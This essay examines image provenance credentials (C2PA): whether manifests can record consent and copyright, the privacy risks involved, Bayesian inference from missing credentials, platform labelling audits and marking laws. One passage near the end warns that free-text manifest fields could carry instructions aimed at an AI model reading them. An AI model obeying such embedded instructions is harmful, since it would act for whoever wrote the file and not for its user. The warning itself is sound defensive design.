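Suppose Nina, a nurse, sits for a portrait by a professional photographer, who licenses it to the magazine. A thorough assertion might look like this:

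| Field | Entry for Nina's portrait |
|---|---|
| Copyright owner | The photographer |
| How she got the copyright | She took the picture as a freelancer |
| Licensee and uses | The magazine, in print and online, until 31 December |
| People shown | Nina |
| What each person agreed to | A portrait, to appear with an article about night shifts |
| What each person knew | Nina had read the article |
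| Pressure on anyone | None |
| Where to check for changes | A web address |
| Signatures | The photographer, the magazine and Nina, each with their own key |

The last row improves on current model-release fields, which a photographer can fill in alone. Here the photographer would need Nina's key to fake her agreement. The completed assertion would be false only if three people with different interests lied or made the same mistake, so it would be better evidence of consent and title than anything in the standard manifest.

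A field recording that a photographer licensed her picture to a magazine would still be testimony, however many people signed it. She may have sold all her rights to an agency years ago in a contract she barely read. She would then sign the entry in good faith, even though she had no right to grant the licence. The manifest would be the same if she still owned the rights, so the entry doesn't establish who owns the copyright.

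### Recording that something didn't happen

A sale leaves a contract and a payment to record, but "Pressure: none" means that no pressure was applied, so there is no event to log. Jia and colleagues point out that cryptographic checks can't reveal events that nobody recorded. A man who had threatened Nina would be unlikely to record the threat, so the checks wouldn't reveal it.

A complete list can establish that something didn't happen. The philosopher David Armstrong argued that the world doesn't need a separate negative fact for everything that is not so, because one further fact, that these are all the facts there are, is enough. The allActionsIncluded flag applies this idea on a small scale by marking a list of edits as complete. A program can often set the flag accurately because it carries out the edits itself. Nobody has such a complete view of Nina's life. To support "none" in the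 same way, someone would need a list of everything anyone had said to her about the portrait, and good grounds for saying the list was complete.

Institutions that take coercion seriously rely on evidence that falls short of proof. Before a living person in England donates a kidney, an independent assessor interviews the donor and the recipient separately and reports any evidence of duress or coercion. The picture agencies could add a similar field, such as "an assessor spoke to Nina alone on 3 May and saw no sign of pressure". That would be strong evidence, though few magazines would pay for such an interview to publish a portrait. A frightened woman could still convince the assessor that she was willing, and the entry would then be true even though her consent was not free.

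### Concepts with an "unless"

The trouble with "none" goes deeper than the difficulty of checking it. In a 1949 paper, *The Ascription of Responsibility and Rights*, the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart considered how a student learns what a contract is. The student first learns the positive conditions, which include an offer, an acceptance and usually something given in return. But these conditions can all hold without there being an enforceable contract, so the student must also learn what can defeat one, such as fraud, duress, undue influence or insanity. Hart called concepts like this defeasible, a word he took from property law, where it describes an interest that someone will lose if a certain thing happens. Roughly:

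contract = offer and acceptance and something in return, unless D₁ or D₂ or D₃ or …

If the list of conditions that defeat consent were finite, the picture agencies could give each one its own field. Hart doubted that a general phrase such as "true, full and free consent" could replace the list. On this view, calling consent "free" rules out duress, trickery and the other conditions, but doesn't add a separate fact that a form could record.

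Hart disowned the paper in 1968, after other philosophers attacked its main thesis that calling something a person's action ascribes responsibility to them and doesn't describe anything. The point about "unless" doesn't depend on that thesis, and legal theorists still use it.

Courts can leave the list of defences open because they don't have to check every one. A judge who has seen an offer and an acceptance can enforce the contract unless the defendant raises a defence, which the defendant has good reason to do. People who read a manifest usually don't hear from anyone with a reason to object.

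Jonathan Dancy makes a related distinction in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). If I promised to help you move house, my promise is a reason to help. Dancy calls the fact that nobody forced me to promise an enabler rather than a second reason, because without it the promise would give me no reason to help. Duress would be a disabler. So the short list of facts that make an act wrong, or make a use of a picture permissible, may be complete, and a disabler can still change the verdict. An agency designing the form can record only the short list, which doesn't guarantee the verdict, or it can also try to record the absence of every possible disabler, without knowing when it has covered them all.

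A single field reading "valid consent: yes" would be enough if whoever filled it in never made a mistake, so the number of fields is not the obstacle. The agencies need a finite set of plain facts that people can check one by one, without first deciding whether the consent was valid. I doubt that such a set exists for consent. Legal title is more promising, because legislatures and courts write down its rules and can limit the exceptions.

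### Whether the cases share a pattern

John McDowell's argument that outsiders can't predict how a community will apply its evaluative words leads to a stronger claim. In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), he suggested that the things such a word covers may have nothing in common that anyone could state in neutral terms. Philosophers now call this shapelessness. It is compatible with supervenience, which requires only that two cases with exactly the same facts get the same verdict. The different sets of facts that get that verdict may still form no pattern.

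People might describe as "exploitative" a close-up of a mother at her son's funeral, a charity's picture of a hungry child, or a clinic's advertisement showing a patient who needed the fee. Grief, poverty and money are each involved in some of these pictures, but also in many that nobody would object to. If McDowell is right, designers who wanted a field for every relevant fact would have only a list of past cases to work from.

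Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that people learn a word like "right" from a limited number of examples, then apply it to new cases and often agree. If the examples had nothing descriptive in common, learners would have nothing to pick up, and their later agreement could not be explained. They conclude that there must be a descriptive pattern, even if it is very complicated.

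McDowell's defenders answer that learners come to share the evaluative concerns that explain why people use the word, and can then see that a new case is exploitative. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can ask how learners see this. Learners have only the ordinary facts of the new case to respond to, so any reliable response has to track some pattern in those facts.

I find this last step persuasive, but it gives the picture agencies little help, because a pattern that people can follow may be far too intricate to put on a form. Children, for example, can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical long before they can state the rule it breaks, and linguists are still working on some of the rules. The dispute also matters more for words like "deceptive" and "exploitative", which leave a lot to judgment, than for copyright ownership, where most questions have a rule that a lawyer could look up.

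### Changes after the signature

A form that covered everything at the moment of signing could still go out of date, for example if Nina withdrew her consent. Some later events also change how the law treats what has already happened. Suppose the photographer's assistant, without authority, licenses the portrait to the magazine in the photographer's name. The magazine downloads it on Monday, and the photographer approves the deal on Friday. Under English law, her approval normally makes the licence count as valid from Monday. If the magazine instead obtained its licence by misrepresentation, the photographer may be able to rescind the contract, and the law will then treat it as if it had never existed.

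A field can't include decisions the photographer makes after someone fills it in. The sketched assertion handles this by giving a web address where readers can check for changes. Readers would then rely on a record that someone keeps up to date outside the file, like the records governments have long kept for land.

### Registers that create ownership

The assertion describes ownership that exists whether or not anyone records it. In some land registers, by contrast, registering a transfer makes the buyer the owner. Under the older system of deeds, a buyer's lawyer had to trace the land through a chain of earlier sales, and one forged deed could invalidate every later owner's claim. Robert Torrens, a politician in South Australia, designed a replacement that took effect there in 1858 and later spread to New Zealand and many other places. The state keeps a single register under his system,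 and lawyers call the principle "title by registration".

*Frazer v Walker*, a New Zealand case that the Privy Council in London decided in 1967, shows how far this goes. Mrs Frazer borrowed money against land that she and her husband owned, and forged his signature on the mortgage. The lenders, who knew nothing of the forgery, registered the mortgage. When nobody repaid the loan they sold the land to Walker, who registered his purchase. Mr Frazer had never agreed to any of it, but Walker kept the land. In general terms:

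p is the registered owner ⇒ p owns the land, unless p was party to a fraud or another exception applies

The land register is the strongest case for thinking that better records could close the gap. If Mr Frazer had signed the mortgage himself, the register and the legal owner would both be the same, so the forgery doesn't make a same-record pair for legal ownership. By law, the entry determines who owns the land rather than just being evidence of it. Nobody has to prove that every earlier deed was genuine, and the register changes when the land changes hands again.

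Hart's "unless" still applies to registered land, though with a much shorter list of exceptions. A court can take the land back from a registered owner who took part in a fraud, and some rights, such as certain short leases, bind the owner without appearing in the register. Registration also doesn't mean that Mr Frazer suffered no wrong. Torrens systems usually include a fund to compensate people who lose land in this way, which would make little sense if they had lost nothing. Someone who agrees with Nozick that a holding is just only if its history is just could say that the land was still rightfully Mr Frazer's.

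### What a register could settle about pictures

Copyright is the best candidate for similar treatment. A legislature could make a licence valid only if it appears in a national register. The magazine would be listed and the intruder wouldn't, so anyone who knew who held a copy could look up whether that holder had a licence. This would work even though the magazine's copy and the intruder's are identical. The manifest would need only a reference number.

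The law already gives people some reason to record who owns a copyright. In the United States, a copyright buyer who doesn't record the transfer in time can lose the copyright to a later buyer who didn't know about the first sale and records first. But the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, bars its members from making foreign authors' copyright depend on formalities such as registration, and few people would register every photograph on their phones.

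Other rules could make parts of the remaining properties depend on facts that can be recorded. A legislature could decide that only registered refusals count as opting out of AI training. A poetry prize could require entrants to credit every source on the entry form, which would settle when credit was due, though the judges would still have to find out whether a poet had copied anything. This approach would work less well for deception, because a government can specify the label that an advertisement must carry but can't legislate what viewers will believe when they see the advertisement.

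Coerced consent can't be handled this way. Under English law, for example, a woman whose family forces her through a wedding is normally married until a court annuls the marriage. The ceremony and the register can create the marriage, but they can't make her consent voluntary.

Suppose a legislature nevertheless declared that a registered release is conclusive proof of consent to publication. A man who threatened Nina until she signed would then have her consent in the new legal sense, but she would have the same complaint against him as before. Her consent is required so that she makes the decision, and this rule would let someone else make it for her with a threat. Torrens law doesn't go that far even for land. It protects Walker, who did nothing wrong, but not owners who registered their title through their own fraud, who are in the same position as the man who threatened Nina. Money can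 also partly make up for lost land, but it can't undo the publication of an intimate picture.

### What a fuller record gives away

Anyone with the file could read a completed consent-and-title assertion and learn who Nina is, what she does, what she agreed to and where to find the terms. If the picture is intimate, the assertion would attach her name to the image she least wants it attached to. The entries most informative about coercion, such as who was in the room and whether she depended on him for money, are also the most invasive.

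Kaye and Dixon, who reviewed C2PA for the World Privacy Forum, found that more parties can read its metadata than the labels on public websites suggest. By design, every company in a file's provenance chain can read all the unredacted metadata in machine-readable form. Kaye and Dixon also cite warnings in C2PA's own documents, for example that in countries that issue digital certificates to all citizens, a government could use them to suppress speech or persecute journalists. C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment* adds that someone could combine provenance data with other sources to target particular groups.

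The human rights group WITNESS examined these risks in *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, launched in July 2026 with Jacobo Castellanos as lead author. It describes seven scenarios and, according to WITNESS's *reclaiming trust together* (2026), three routes to harm: misuse by regulators, capture of the system's architecture and failures of implementation. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes two of the scenarios at length. In one, a documentary maker enters her name when she sets up a new editing program, which by default adds her account details to every file she exports. Months later she films managers confronting workers who are trying to organize, and anonymously sends a press freedom group the clip, which contains her name.

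In the other, an organization documents war crimes and leaves its name out of its footage from a conflict zone. It also publishes elsewhere under its own name, using the same software. The software's signature appears on both sets of files, and few people in the region use that software. A government can therefore work out who filmed in the war zone by combining the manifests, even though the organization made no false or careless entry in either.

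These scenarios are fictional, so they show what the technology permits, not how often such cases occur. WITNESS supports provenance technology and calls it increasingly necessary, but it warns that checking a credential can send a request to an outside server, which may log who looked at which picture, when and from where. If the sketched assertion required readers to visit a web address to find out whether Nina still agreed to publication, whoever ran the server could compile a list of the people who viewed her picture.

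A fuller record may endanger the people who would benefit most from it. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026), a study of the risks of synthetic voices, gives as examples whistleblowers and victims recording domestic abuse. Both may need to prove that a recording is authentic while hiding their identity, location or device from someone who could retaliate.

### Proving less

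Cryptographers have ways to reduce this conflict. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, describes options that range from pseudonyms to full anonymity. One of Paquin's examples is a photographer documenting human rights abuses who wants to disclose that she works for a particular news agency, but not her name. An anonymous credential can do this, typically as follows:

1. The agency gives each of its photographers a signed credential.
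2. The photographer's software computes a proof that she holds such a credential, and ties the proof to the hash of her picture.
3. Viewers check the proof with the agency's public key. They learn that one of its photographers signed the picture, but not which one.

The proof in step 2 is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. If n photographers could have signed, a viewer with no other information has a 1 in n chance of naming the right one, so the proof gives little protection when an agency has only two people in a besieged city. Full anonymity also protects a photographer who stages a scene, since the agency can't find out who signed the photo. Some designs let a trusted party identify the signer, but a government could pressure that party to do so.

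Similar proofs can hide a single fact in a manifest. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) applies them to C2PA assertions, including those about location. C2PA's ordinary redaction deletes an assertion and whatever evidence it contained. With a proof about distance, a photographer could keep part of that evidence. If p is the signed position of the camera, c the centre of a city and r a radius, she would prove only that:

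‖p − c‖ ≤ r

Viewers would learn that the recorded position was in the city, without learning that it was the kitchen of the person who hid her.

Another approach is to collect less information. *Semantic Non-Assembly* (2026) proposes a system for authenticating photographs whose registry holds only hashes and approximate times. According to the paper, no component keeps device identifiers or the photographer's identity, but its limitations section says that someone with access to a validator's internal records could identify the device. The protection therefore depends on who controls the validators, and the design limits how many one owner may hold and spreads them across several countries. The system is not designed to exclude staged scenes, which pass verification if a registered, unmodified camera took the picture.

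Nina could use the same methods to prove, without giving her name, that everyone in the portrait had signed a release. The proof would be just as valid if someone had forced her to sign, and a picture editor who felt uneasy about the photograph could not call her to ask.

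## What a person or an AI system can infer from a credential or its absence

A picture editor who can't call anyone to check a picture still has to decide whether to publish it. Even when a credential can't settle whether the picture is genuine, its presence or absence can change how likely that is. Most pictures that reach a newsroom have no credential, so editors mostly have to decide what to infer from its absence.

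### Updating on a missing credential

Let "fake" mean an AI-generated picture that someone presents as a photograph. Bayes' rule in odds form is:

odds of fake afterwards = odds of fake before × P(no credential | fake) / P(no credential | genuine)

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of the pictures an editor receives are fake, so the odds are 1 to 9. If 99% of fake pictures and 95% of genuine ones lack credentials, then:

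1/9 × 0.99/0.95 ≈ 0.116, a probability of about 10.4%

The editor has learned almost nothing from the missing credential. But suppose nearly every camera signs its pictures and the signatures stay attached, so that only 10% of genuine pictures lack a credential, against 95% of fakes:

1/9 × 0.95/0.10 ≈ 1.056, a probability of about 51%

If 1,000 pictures arrived under these conditions, 185 would have no credential, and 90 of those would be genuine. The editor could reasonably ask the photographers of those 185 pictures for their original files, but not accuse them of fraud. Jia and colleagues similarly argue that AI detectors' scores may be good enough for deciding what to check first but far too weak to support a public accusation.

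When credentials are rare, the presence of one is more informative than its absence. If 1% of fakes and 5% of genuine pictures have a credential, finding one lowers the probability that a picture is fake from 10% to about 2%.

These calculations apply to credentials that record a camera capture. Other credentials mark a picture as AI output, and their absence makes it more likely, not less, that the picture is a photograph. If AI companies labelled everything they produced and nobody removed the labels, an unlabelled picture would probably be a photograph.

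The same rule applies to theft, with different figures. If websites strip manifests from licensed copies too, the ratio stays close to 1 and a missing manifest is little evidence of theft, even though a thief has some reason to strip a manifest that names the photographer.

### How often credentials survive

The figures in the formula are for pictures as the editor receives them, which may have lost credentials along the way. Jia and colleagues define a signal's durability as the probability that someone can still recover it after typical handling, given that it was recoverable before. So:

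P(credential arrives) = P(credential attached) × durability

If every camera signed every photograph but websites removed 19 out of 20 manifests, 95% of genuine photographs would arrive without one, as in the example where a missing manifest hardly matters.

The real share of pictures without a credential is probably higher. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, a running count of manifests in the pictures IPTC's software fetches, showed 15 manifests in 6,845 pictures in mid-2026, or 0.22%. If genuine photographs have credentials at that rate and fakes never do, a missing credential raises a 10% probability that a picture is fake to 10.02%.

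In the newest test of what platforms do with credentials, *Drowning in AI Slop* (21 September 2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues asked ten popular AI tools for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down the street. Not every tool made both, so there were 17 files. Fifteen of them contained machine-readable signs of AI origin, such as a manifest, ordinary metadata or an invisible watermark. The researchers posted the files from empty accounts and found 24 hours later that the platforms had automatically labelled 36 of 59 uploads.

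The news site Indicator ran a larger test in March, with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools:

| Platform | Labelled in March (Indicator) | Labelled in September (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | 14 of 17 |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 |
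| YouTube | Roughly half | 5 of 8 |

In its first audit, in October 2025, Indicator found correct labels on 169 of 516 posts. The platforms seem to be improving, Instagram most of all, but the two 2026 tests used different files from different tools, and 17 files is a small sample.

TikTok says that it reads C2PA metadata, but it labelled neither of the two OpenAI files, even though both had manifests that an ordinary validator could check. Incompatible versions of the C2PA standard may partly explain such failures. IPTC says that OpenAI and Google use different versions, and in the March audit Pinterest detected OpenAI's manifests but not Google's.

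A label on the platform also doesn't mean the credential has survived. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts, most of the original signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own checking tools could still detect. TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded files, but the other platforms mostly didn't. Someone who saves a labelled picture from Instagram and sends it to a friend may therefore pass on a copy with neither a label nor a manifest.

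Websites often remove manifests just to make pictures load faster. Fastly, which delivers web content for other businesses, says its image optimizer strips embedded metadata by default. Customers can now choose to keep the manifest, but Fastly then adds its own, which takes up about 12.5 KB plus the size of any thumbnail. A newspaper that uses the optimizer and has never changed the default will strip the credentials from its own photographers' pictures.

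These audits used AI-generated files, so they don't show how often a camera's signature survives. But cameras and AI generators put their manifests in the same part of the file, and software that discards metadata to save space will usually discard either kind. C2PA works only if every stage from capture to display follows the standard, according to a June 2026 analysis by the think tank RAND, *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*, as cited by Make Influence, a marketing company's blog.

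### Doubt about genuine pictures

In early July 2026 a fake photograph of the American senator Mitch McConnell on life support spread on social media. *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* (Schellmann and Kshirsagar, 2026) reports that detection tools eventually exposed it because it contained an AI generator's invisible watermark. A few days later McConnell's office released a real photograph to end the speculation about his health. Some tools found no trace of AI and others gave a low probability that it was AI-generated, but none could prove it was genuine.

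An AI watermark is strong evidence that a picture was made with AI, but many AI pictures never had one or have lost it, so its absence is only weak evidence that the picture came from a camera. A valid capture signature would have helped McConnell's office more than any number of negative detector results. Schellmann and Kshirsagar describe a workshop where journalists also wanted a yes or no, and complained that a tool's 70% confidence was of little use to them.

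People can exploit this uncertainty to dismiss real evidence of their wrongdoing as AI-generated. Researchers call the benefit they gain the "liar's dividend". For example, a mayor filmed taking cash can argue that the video is fake because it has no credential. When 95% of genuine videos lack credentials, this argument is very weak, but many voters won't know the figure.

Someone who wants to discredit a genuine picture can also strip its credential. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) list spreading uncertainty about where media came from as one motive for removing credentials. They also expect people to become more sceptical of unsigned pictures as signed ones become common. That scepticism would be rational up to a point, as the 51% figure illustrates. But the 90 genuine pictures without credentials in that example wouldn't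 be a random sample of genuine pictures, because many would come from people with old phones, or from people who had removed their credentials because a government might use them to find out who was filming.

### What the marking laws require

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026. Young and colleagues summarize its duties, which arrive in stages:

| From | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
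| August 2026 | Providers of generative AI | Put a hidden mark in AI output, offer users a visible one, and give the public a tool to detect the provider's content |
| January 2027 | Large online platforms | Detect standard provenance data, keep it where technically feasible, and let users inspect it |
| January 2027 | Websites that host AI systems | Not knowingly offer systems that leave out the required marks |
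| January 2028 | Makers of new cameras, phones and recorders | Give users the option of including provenance data |

The hidden mark must include details such as the provider's name, the version of the AI system and the date. The listed duties don't include recording whether the people shown consented or whether the user had rights to the source material.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since the same day in August. Providers of generative AI must mark their output in a machine-readable form, and those who use AI to make a deepfake must visibly disclose that they did. The Act's definition of a deepfake covers realistic AI images of existing places, objects and events as well as people. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Systems already on the market had extra time to comply, four months according to Rijsbosch and colleagues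 and three according to Fastly, which ended on 2 December at the latest.

The AI Act doesn't require people acting in a purely personal capacity to disclose their deepfakes, which could exempt a large share of social media users. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks such as harm to elections. It lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure but doesn't strictly require them. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined how often platforms apply such labels, using 500 of the 10,722 posts they collected in late August 2026 with keywords such as "war", "flood" and "deepfake". Only 33% of the deepfakes they identified in posts about systemic risks had a platform label, and these deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

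Compulsory marking of AI output affects what a missing mark means. Suppose again that 10% of pictures are fake and that 5% of genuine pictures have a credential. If 60% of fakes still have their AI mark when people see them, an unmarked picture is fake with this probability:

1/9 × 0.40/0.95 ≈ 0.047, a probability of about 4.5%

A missing mark is now mildly reassuring, but the 60% is an average over careless users, jokers and people who work hard to deceive. If determined forgers strip 99% of their marks, the ratio for their pictures is 0.99/0.95, and the probability is back at about 10.4%. A viewer used to seeing labels on AI pictures will therefore trust an unmarked picture too much when someone has worked to deceive them.

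Checkers would have to treat a missing mark as suspicious to deter people from removing marks. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that this would require applying provenance tools to all content, synthetic or not. California's rule for cameras is a step toward this, but it only gives users the option of marking their content, and people will keep using older cameras for years.

Young and colleagues also doubt that providers can do everything the law requires. California requires marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where feasible, but novices can already remove visible marks with AI tools, and skilled attackers can remove even the best invisible ones. Young and colleagues warn that platforms may display unsigned metadata, which anyone can edit, because California's rule covers any provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard.

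### How viewers interpret credentials

In a 2023 experiment, Kevin Feng and colleagues asked 595 people in the US and UK to judge how accurate and trustworthy pictures and videos on social media were, with and without provenance information (details of their origin and edits). This information often made participants doubt deceptive media, particularly when it revealed a composite. But when the researchers presented the information as incomplete or invalid, some participants also stopped believing honest media.

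Feng and colleagues concluded that people confuse the credibility of a record with the credibility of the picture. This is the clearest evidence that some viewers treat a valid credential as a sign of truth. If a validator reports a broken hash, such a viewer may decide that the event never happened, even if the hash broke only because a website resized the picture.

Labels can also change which content people believe. In a 2020 study of news headlines with more than 5,000 participants, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that attaching warnings to some false headlines made the headlines without warnings seem more accurate, which they called the implied truth effect. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite recent studies finding that AI labels can similarly increase belief in misleading AI content that has no label. They also cite studies in which labels helped viewers recognize AI content but reduced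 their belief in true claims illustrated with it.

Even viewers who believe a correct label may not be able to ignore what they have seen. In 2026 experiments by Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky, participants watched a deepfake of a person confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many who had been warned the video was fake still let it influence their judgment of the person's guilt.

Outside an experiment, viewers may not notice the information. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that Instagram and YouTube put some AI labels only in the post's description, one or two taps away. Each platform also uses its own wording and symbols, and several studies they cite found that viewers were confused about what the labels meant.

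### What an AI system receives

When someone gives a chatbot a picture, the surrounding software usually decodes the file into pixels, resizes the image and converts it into numbers for the model. The manifest is stored outside the pixels, so the model doesn't receive it unless the software reads it separately and passes on the contents. An invisible watermark may survive in the pixels, but reading it normally takes a dedicated detector.

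*Are C2PA metadata chunks intentionally stripped from images uploaded to ChatGPT?*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes what seems to be an example. The user uploaded an AI-generated PNG file to ChatGPT and found that the copy available in the chat contained only a header, the image data and an end marker. OpenAI's separate verification page detected both Content Credentials and a watermark in the original. This is a single report, but it shows why a chatbot may say a picture "has no credentials" when only the chatbot's copy lacks them.

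Without the manifest, an AI system has to judge from the pixels, as a detector does. Jia and colleagues compare detectors on a benchmark that includes re-digitized pictures, such as photographs of a screen. DRCT classified 89.6% of the pictures correctly overall but only 64.3% of the re-digitized ones. DIRE classified 79.4% correctly overall but only 1.4% of the re-digitized ones. People do little better than chance at telling some AI-generated faces from real ones.

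The software could instead validate the manifest and give the model the result as text. The text should name the signer, report any validation errors and separate the statements the signer vouches for from those that came from elsewhere. Pasting in the whole manifest would be risky, because its free-text fields could contain instructions meant for the model.

Even a very good model gets the same input whether Nina's former boyfriend posted her picture against her will or at her request. A chatbot that can search the web may do better, for example by finding the bank's announcement of a coin sale, but that evidence comes from outside the file.

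Platforms' labelling programs are the largest AI-related systems that currently act on manifests. The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* reports that creators can usually correct a label that YouTube applied by mistake, but not if they made the video with YouTube's own AI tools or if its C2PA metadata indicates that it is entirely AI-generated. YouTube therefore treats the manifest as close to conclusive about AI origin, which is reasonable as long as nobody has attached a false one. The rule also depends on YouTube's software reading the manifest. In the September test, YouTube failed to label the videos from OpenAI and Grok, although both had manifests that a validator could check.

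C2PA (2026) announced in July that TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated, using Content Credentials, invisible watermarks and creators' own disclosures. The announcement doesn't break down the total by method or give an error rate, so readers can't tell how many labels came from Content Credentials or how many were correct.

### Combining manifests, watermarks and fingerprints

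Manifests are precise but easily lost, while invisible watermarks often survive uploads but may contain only a reference number. Young and colleagues worked out what a validator could conclude from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints together. They assumed that an AI company creates and signs a picture on its own secure servers, adds a watermark, computes a fingerprint, and stores a copy of the manifest that the watermark and fingerprint both lead back to. They counted 60 combinations of results, allowing for attacks and errors.

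Only 20 of the 60 give high confidence, and all of these come down to two situations:

1. The manifest is still attached, its signature is valid and its hash matches the file.
2. The manifest is missing, but the watermark leads to a stored copy whose hash matches the file.

In either case, the validator has established that this is the file the company signed and that nobody has changed the company's statements about it. Because the company ran the AI system, it can vouch for facts such as which model made the picture. It usually can't vouch for the user's right to the photograph that the model altered.

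If a website has removed a picture's manifest and also compressed the picture, the recovered hash won't match the picture, and the result no longer counts as high confidence. Young and colleagues advise against showing such results to the public, who might trust them too much, though investigators could use them. They give fingerprints a smaller role because unrelated pictures can have matching fingerprints.

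If a file has no manifest, watermark or matching fingerprint, the validator can't tell whether someone removed the evidence or it never existed. Young and colleagues expect this result for most files until C2PA is more widespread.

The combination also protects against some misleading labels. In one of their scenarios, an attacker takes a genuine photograph and makes a trivial change with an AI tool, which adds a watermark and an accurate manifest. A checker that reads only the watermark may report that the picture is AI-generated or AI-modified, which could discredit it. A checker that recovers the full manifest can show a thumbnail of the original and the small area that changed, so viewers can decide whether the edit matters.

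Young and colleagues don't think high confidence is possible for a conventional camera that signs offline, and they want manufacturers to protect the signing process with secure hardware. The pug image signed by a Nikon camera is an example of what worries them.

The combination shows where a file came from and whether anyone has changed it since, but it can't distinguish the intruder's copy of the photograph from the magazine's.
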